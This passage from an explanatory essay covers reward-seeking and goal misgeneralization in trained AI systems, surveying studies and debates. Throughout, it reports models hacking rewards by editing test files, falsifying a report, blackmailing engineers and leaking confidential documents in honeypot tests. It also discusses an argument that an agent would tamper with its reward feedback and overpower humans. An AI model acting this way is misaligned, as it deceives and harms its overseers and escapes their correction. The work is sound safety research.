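The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. A second task, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

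The method also identified models that hack their rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the use of comprehensions, in the direction the grader favoured, was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the hacking one. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the hacking models had learned something broader than that behaviour. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, so it is unclear how general this is.

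### What a change of belief can and can't test

An ordinary Python task doesn't distinguish pleasing users from satisfying the grader, because users usually don't care whether a program uses a loop and the grader usually doesn't reward it either way. Once the model has seen the documents, the same task does distinguish them, because the model believes that users want something different from what the grader rewards. The environment stays the same, and the designers don't have to find a flaw in a real grader.

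But they can't easily turn this test into training. If they start rewarding the copy that sides with the users, the grader now rewards the users' preference, so a reward-seeking model can learn that the documents were out of date and go on following the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect the same problem with alignment training in general, which may teach a capable reward-seeker what its graders want without changing its goal.

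The measure also doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both change their behaviour when they learn something new about the grader. The reward-seeker does so to get the reward, and the schemer does so to protect its plans. A model governed by a kludge of habits would be less likely to react, since its habits don't depend on beliefs about a grader.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two on a broad set of other prompts. Models often recalled the documents poorly in more complex tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their recipe repeatedly to get reliable results. If the method finds no reward-seeking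 in a new model, there may be none, or the model may not have absorbed the documents. Flaws in the documents matter less for the comparison of early and late checkpoints, because both trained on the same ones. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and judged that none accounted for the rise.

### An agent that runs the test itself

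A sufficiently capable agent might distinguish two explanations of its reward without help from researchers. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues this for an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send this agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them. The paper adds that "no observation can refute that".

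The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximize its reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so future rewards could follow either one.

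To find out whether its reward depends on the box or the camera, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the box. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera records, whatever the state of the world. The agent has created a separating situation, in the sense used for the coin, and tried the action that distinguishes the two goals, and the result supports the goal its designers did not want.

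The agent would lose little reward by running the test compared with what it could gain from the result. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the reward is the number the camera sees, a card showing a 1 would earn an extra 0.4 at every later step, worth about 400 in total after discounting. Even if the agent gives this only a 1% chance, the expected gain is about 4, while the test loses at most one step's reward of 0.6.

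Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its rewards, and that it doesn't start out strongly convinced that its reward depends on the box rather than the camera. They also assume that it chooses actions for what it can learn from them and can interfere with its own feedback. The policy gradient doesn't credit actions for the information they provide, so training by itself doesn't produce an agent that tests these explanations, though a model that learned to experiment on other problems might apply the skill here. They further conclude that, to protect its camera, such an agent would use up the energy people need to live. This conclusion also requires that the agent could gain great power and defeat humans who resisted.

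Critics mostly dispute the assumption about what the agent wants. A monk can predict that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and refuse it, because taking it would change what the monk cares about. Similarly, an AI might understand exactly how its reward works without having reward as its goal. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* takes the same position. Cohen replied that the argument applies to any agent that chooses actions to maximize predicted reward, whatever its deeper reason. A critic answered that someone who wants to win a video game, but not by cheating, plays very well without choosing actions that way.

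The disagreement is partly about priors. If training has already given the agent a firm goal involving the world, learning how the camera works gives it new ways to pursue that goal without changing it. If the agent is still working out its goal from its rewards, the experiment with the paper can determine which goal it adopts. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns this second kind of agent, and it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning produces such agents.

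### Training with reasons

When several goals earn the same reward, reward alone doesn't determine which one a model learns, so developers have looked for other ways to influence this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Anthropic tried on its Claude models. The researchers used staged scenarios called honeypots, in which an AI pursuing a task has a chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes done so. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

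Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined similar temptations, but its misbehaviour rate in the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the examples with extra instructions that led the AI to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI declined the temptation in both sets of examples, so the further improvement came from the added discussion.

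In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has no temptation to resist. About 3 million tokens of these conversations gave the same improvement as a honeypot dataset 28 times as large. Their quality mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer in a final step to fit Anthropic's written constitution, and 19% without that step.

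The two datasets differed most on tests unlike their training examples. Training on honeypots reduced misbehaviour in similar honeypots but did not improve results on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Thousands of refusals in similar scenes fit both "act ethically" and "refuse when a scene looks like this". The advice conversations contain no such scenes, so they fit the second rule badly. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can make the test less able to detect problems without making the model much better.

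They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of which were about the honeypots. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Most of the experiments used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have recognized it from pretraining.

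Results elsewhere suggest that explanations help in some settings and not in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 18.4% of the time. The rate fell to 6.3% with training answers that had the other model's reasoning stripped out, and to 3.1% with the reasoning included, so most of the drop did not come from the reasoning itself.

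*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared ways of training OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution. After reinforcement learning on the constitution, no model showed egregious misalignment in an evaluation of whether misalignment spreads from narrow training to unrelated questions. But milder misalignment appeared in 40.5% of answers from the model whose rules were grounded in values and 32.5% from the model with bare rules, compared with 1.0% from the original model. Grounding the rules in values did not lower the rate, though the mild category includes answers flagged as politically sensitive, so these figures don't measure the same thing as the honeypots. In a separate evaluation of models acting as agents, two of the trained models, including the one with bare rules, forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in examples where the original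 model declined.

None of these methods changes what happens when a grader rewards the wrong action. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their method to reduce the risk of a model learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it. They say developers would still need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

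## What decides a distinction that was never tested, and whether it matters

No environment can separate the intended goal from reward-seeking, but most distinctions that training leaves open have a more ordinary cause. Either the designers never moved the coin, or the policy never went where it would have noticed. The argument that this is dangerous has five steps:

1. Reward changes the network only through the trajectories that the policy samples.
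2. Some separating situations never occur in those trajectories, and in others the policy acts the same way every time.
3. Reward then puts no direct pressure on the choice between concept and correlate, so the choice depends on how the network generalizes from the rest of its training.
4. That generalization may favour the correlate.
5. The system will meet some of these situations once people use it.

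If all five hold, a capable system will sometimes pursue the wrong goal, and its training rewards will have given no warning.

### What else shapes the network

Pretraining changes a language model's weights without rewarding any action, and so did training on Anthropic's documents about its constitution. Neither method compares two actions in a separating situation and strengthens the better one. Both affect how the network generalizes, so they matter to the third and fourth steps but don't undermine the first.

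Varied training environments may still miss the situations that separate two concepts, even if an adversary searches for levels with high regret, because the adversary can choose only among variations that the designers built in. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same bookings. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant. To include this situation in training, its designers would have had to think of a pandemic. The paper adds that training always holds many other features fixed, such as the absence of a major world war.

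### Untested does not mean random

A network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update in one situation also changes its behaviour in situations outside its training. To measure how orderly this untrained behaviour can be, Brown and Young trained agents with PPO to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had.

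The first set of 108 agents had never encountered two objects at once, so reward had never favoured one object over another. Their choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the chance of choosing one object over another as depending only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually counted for more than colour.

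Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises these values until the goal's total reaches a fixed level $V$. If we leave out interactions between features, an object that shares only the goal's shape ends up with the value

$$V \cdot \frac{s_{\text{shape}}^2}{s_{\text{shape}}^2 + s_{\text{colour}}^2}$$

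where $s$ is a feature's salience, which determines how fast the agent learns to value it. Suppose $V=5$ and shape is twice as salient as colour. After training on a red cross, a blue cross is worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. Given both, the agent goes to the cross in about 95% of the cases in which it reaches either.

In the same model, a preference learned for an earlier goal can persist after training on a later one. If training continues with a black cross, the cross shape already supplies 4 of the 5 points, so training adds only 0.8 to the shape's value and 0.2 to black's. Black would have reached a value of 1 if the agent had trained on the black cross from the start. Red keeps its value of 1, so the agent would choose a red ring over a black one about 69% of the time, even though all its recent rewards came from a black object. Brown and Young observed both effects in real agents: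 values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals held back learning about new features.

A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so it is unclear how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

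### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test, but their agent followed colour, whereas shape decided the choice in Brown and Young's mazes. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

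Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find the cause. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either and get the same reward. If it relies on the green grid, it can't detect a pure red line on a black background, and it goes to the yellow gem. An apparent preference for yellow can therefore come from an arbitrary choice between two grids.

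How an agent resolves an untested distinction can change from one training run to the next. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and their training mazes. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. An agent's choice between a red and a green line explained only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

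These results suggest that designers could train several copies with different seeds and compare them in new situations to find distinctions that training hadn't settled. Shah and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which a system keeps many solutions that fit the training data and asks a person when the solutions disagree. They warn that the system may be too cautious if it requires all the solutions to agree. Comparing copies can also miss a mistake they all share, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agents went wrong in the same way across several seeds.

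Even a single agent's behaviour can be hard to summarize. Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals and that the choice between them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice.

### Do simpler goals win?

If training favors simple goals, designers could predict which goal an agent will learn by comparing how simply each can be described. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suspect that training does favor simple goals, because a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's weights and leaves the rest free. With three weights, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to run into the surface. In CoinRun, they say, "go to the end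 of the level" seems to need fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

They present the idea as a guess and ran no experiments. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. A larger problem is that goals that are simple to describe aren't always simple for a network to learn. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are about equally short, and the outcome depended on colour grids that neither phrase mentions. In the dish game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, extra copies of the dish's grid made agents more likely to follow the dish, even though the goal "go to the dish" hadn't changed. Simplicity may still matter, but designers would have to measure it by how easily the network learns a goal, which they usually don't know in advance.

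Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy can also be easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

None of this shows how often a policy follows the correlate instead of the intended concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't give a probability. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so those examples don't show how common it is either.

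### Does pretraining supply the right concept?

The strongest reason to expect better from language models is that they don't start from random weights. A CoinRun agent has to learn any concept of a coin from reward alone, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about coins, customers and correct programs. Reinforcement learning may only have to strengthen a concept the model already has. This view is supported by the experiment where the correct answer was always option A, in which most of the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems.

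What a model already contains affects how it generalizes, including the mistakes it makes. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied 11 language models that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples, to learn new relations derived from ones they already knew. The new relations generalized better if a simple linear formula could read the answers to the original ones from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. The three answers that this formula ranked highest accounted for 21.5% of the models' mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled them.

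That dependence can also favour the unintended outcome. In 2025 researchers reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect spreads unevenly, and that they could use the model's activations on a question before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried several learning schedules, but found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and were better aligned overall. The model's behaviour on the untrained questions depended heavily on what it was like before the narrow training, and was often bad.

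Even when a model has the right concept, its actions may depend on something else. One model in the option-A experiment worked out the correct answer and then chose A. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but when the expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Gopher's knowledge of what a number is clearly didn't determine when it asked for one, though current models are far more capable.

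*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also suggests that pretraining doesn't always decide the result. For a simplified type of network, it found conditions under which the outcome of fine-tuning doesn't depend on pretraining at all. It describes a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, although an intermediate case allows some of both. Which case applies depends partly on the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. All three studies concern fine-tuning on fixed data, so they are only indirect evidence about on-policy training.

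### Would the situation ever come up?

A policy that avoids a situation during training will probably avoid it afterwards too, as the T-Maze agent avoids the wrong row. The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ that makes a rare situation count for little in training also measures how often the policy will meet it in use. So as long as the policy and its environment stay the same, the mistakes that on-policy training leaves uncorrected would seldom happen.

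But the system will probably handle far more tasks in deployment than it did in training. If a situation arises in one episode in a million, a training run of 50,000 episodes has about a 95% chance of missing it. A system that handles ten million tasks a day would encounter it about ten times a day. The average loss per task is still tiny, but the average is a poor guide when a single mistake could do serious harm.

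Environments also change. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with an expert partner to follow. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop. Nobody had designed this example to fail. The agent met no bad partners in training because its designers never supplied any, not because it avoided them.

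An agent's own success can have the same effect, even if nobody changes the environment. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. When the researchers ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

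### Learning that never stops

If the trouble lies in the gap between training and use, a system that keeps learning might seem to avoid it, because every situation it meets becomes training data and reward should eventually test every distinction that matters. Shah and colleagues examined this idea in Tree Gridworld, a small world where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. The trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy chops less when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, and the world never resets.

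At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so its world usually contained ten trees. Every improvement in chopping raised its reward. The agent was too clumsy to make trees scarce, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" called for the same behaviour. Once it became competent, it kept chopping when only one to three trees remained, and it cleared the forest in most of the 256 parallel copies of the world.

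Reward then tested the distinction. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and it eventually kept about six to nine trees standing. It could recover only because a few trees still grew back when none were left. When Shah and colleagues set that minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

Continual learning can therefore correct a mistake only if learning continues afterward and the mistake affects the reward. It would not help with an action that ends the learning process, such as a system copying itself to a computer where nobody trains it. It also would not help where nobody scores the work, since there would be no reward to learn from.

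### Why untried actions can be a protection

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* treats gaps in exploration partly as a safeguard. People often expect a reinforcement learner to end up pursuing reward for its own sake, partly because of convergence theorems, which state conditions under which an algorithm is sure to find the policy with the highest return. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes each situation's value back to the situations that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the value would spread back step by step until the learner set off to take it.

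Turner answers that real learners don't meet these conditions. People can go through life without trying cocaine, so their brains never receive the reward that would make them want more. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so developers won't build one that explores like that. If an AI never tries tampering with its reward, reward never strengthens tampering. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to such systems, "even in spirit".

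One objection is that an agent might think about reward from the beginning, put some rubbish away because it expects a reward, and have that motive strengthened by training. Turner answers that if the rubbish were in a blue room, the agent could equally put it away because this leads to the wall being blue, and training would strengthen that motive too. Nobody worries about agents that pursue blue walls, and Turner sees no reason to treat reward differently. More generally, if the goal is the only red object in a level, selecting agents for reward also selects them for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to pass on their genes.

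The comparison with the wall is weaker when training is varied. An agent that cares about blue walls loses reward as soon as it has to work in a green room, while one that cares about reward loses none in any room, as long as its beliefs about the reward are right. A critic who replied to the essay similarly argued that, unless the designers' reward is perfect, a system that chooses what it expects to be rewarded will do slightly better than one that tries to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. On this view, the temptation to pursue reward instead of the task comes up during training whenever a grader makes a small mistake.

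Defenders of the essay answered that an agent with a settled goal could refuse to explore. If it likes raspberries and foresees that a very rewarding blueberry would change its tastes, it can avoid the blueberry to keep its goal. Another critic objected that an agent able to predict the change could also predict the reward, and would seek it. Even if the defenders are right, refusing to explore could protect any goal. An agent that has learned to go right could also avoid the displaced coins that would correct it. One participant in the discussion worried about AIs locking in their goals before developers have got them right.

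*When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) gives a different reply by comparing two networks that choose between two levers. The first receives no information and learns to pull the left lever because that lever gives the reward. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its habit. The second receives its own recent rewards as input and is trained while the reward switches levers many times. It changes levers after perhaps five failures, without any change to its weights. A simple training method has thus produced a network that itself finds the reward.

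The swaps matter in this example because they are separating situations, where "pull left" and "pull whichever lever gives reward" lead to different actions. Only the second goal keeps earning reward through the swaps. Turner's argument fits the first network and the critic's fits the second. Which network a modern language model resembles depends partly on how varied the model's training rewards are. A model trained on thousands of tasks with different graders has more to gain from learning what each grader rewards than a robot that only collects rubbish.

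In the 2022 appendices to Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue reward is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of the optimum. Cotra would want researchers to predict such shortfalls correctly many times before relying on that claim. Brown and Young's model is a small step toward this, but only for agents in mazes.

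Some later versions of Turner's thesis are weaker. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) restates it as the claim that current reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. Its author, who has worked in computer security, thinks a system with roughly human abilities could very well cheat in current training. A commenter agreed that this might be possible but would be surprised if it happened, unless the hack were "pretty much laid out on its path".

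Pretraining also weakens the original argument, because a language model already knows what reward is before its first reinforcement learning update. Turner has since accepted this, and now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that training could strengthen a motive to seek reward, though he still does not think this would become the main aim of a system trained in the ordinary way. A model can also easily start to encounter a temptation during training. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a few hacked examples were enough to set off widespread hacking during reinforcement learning.
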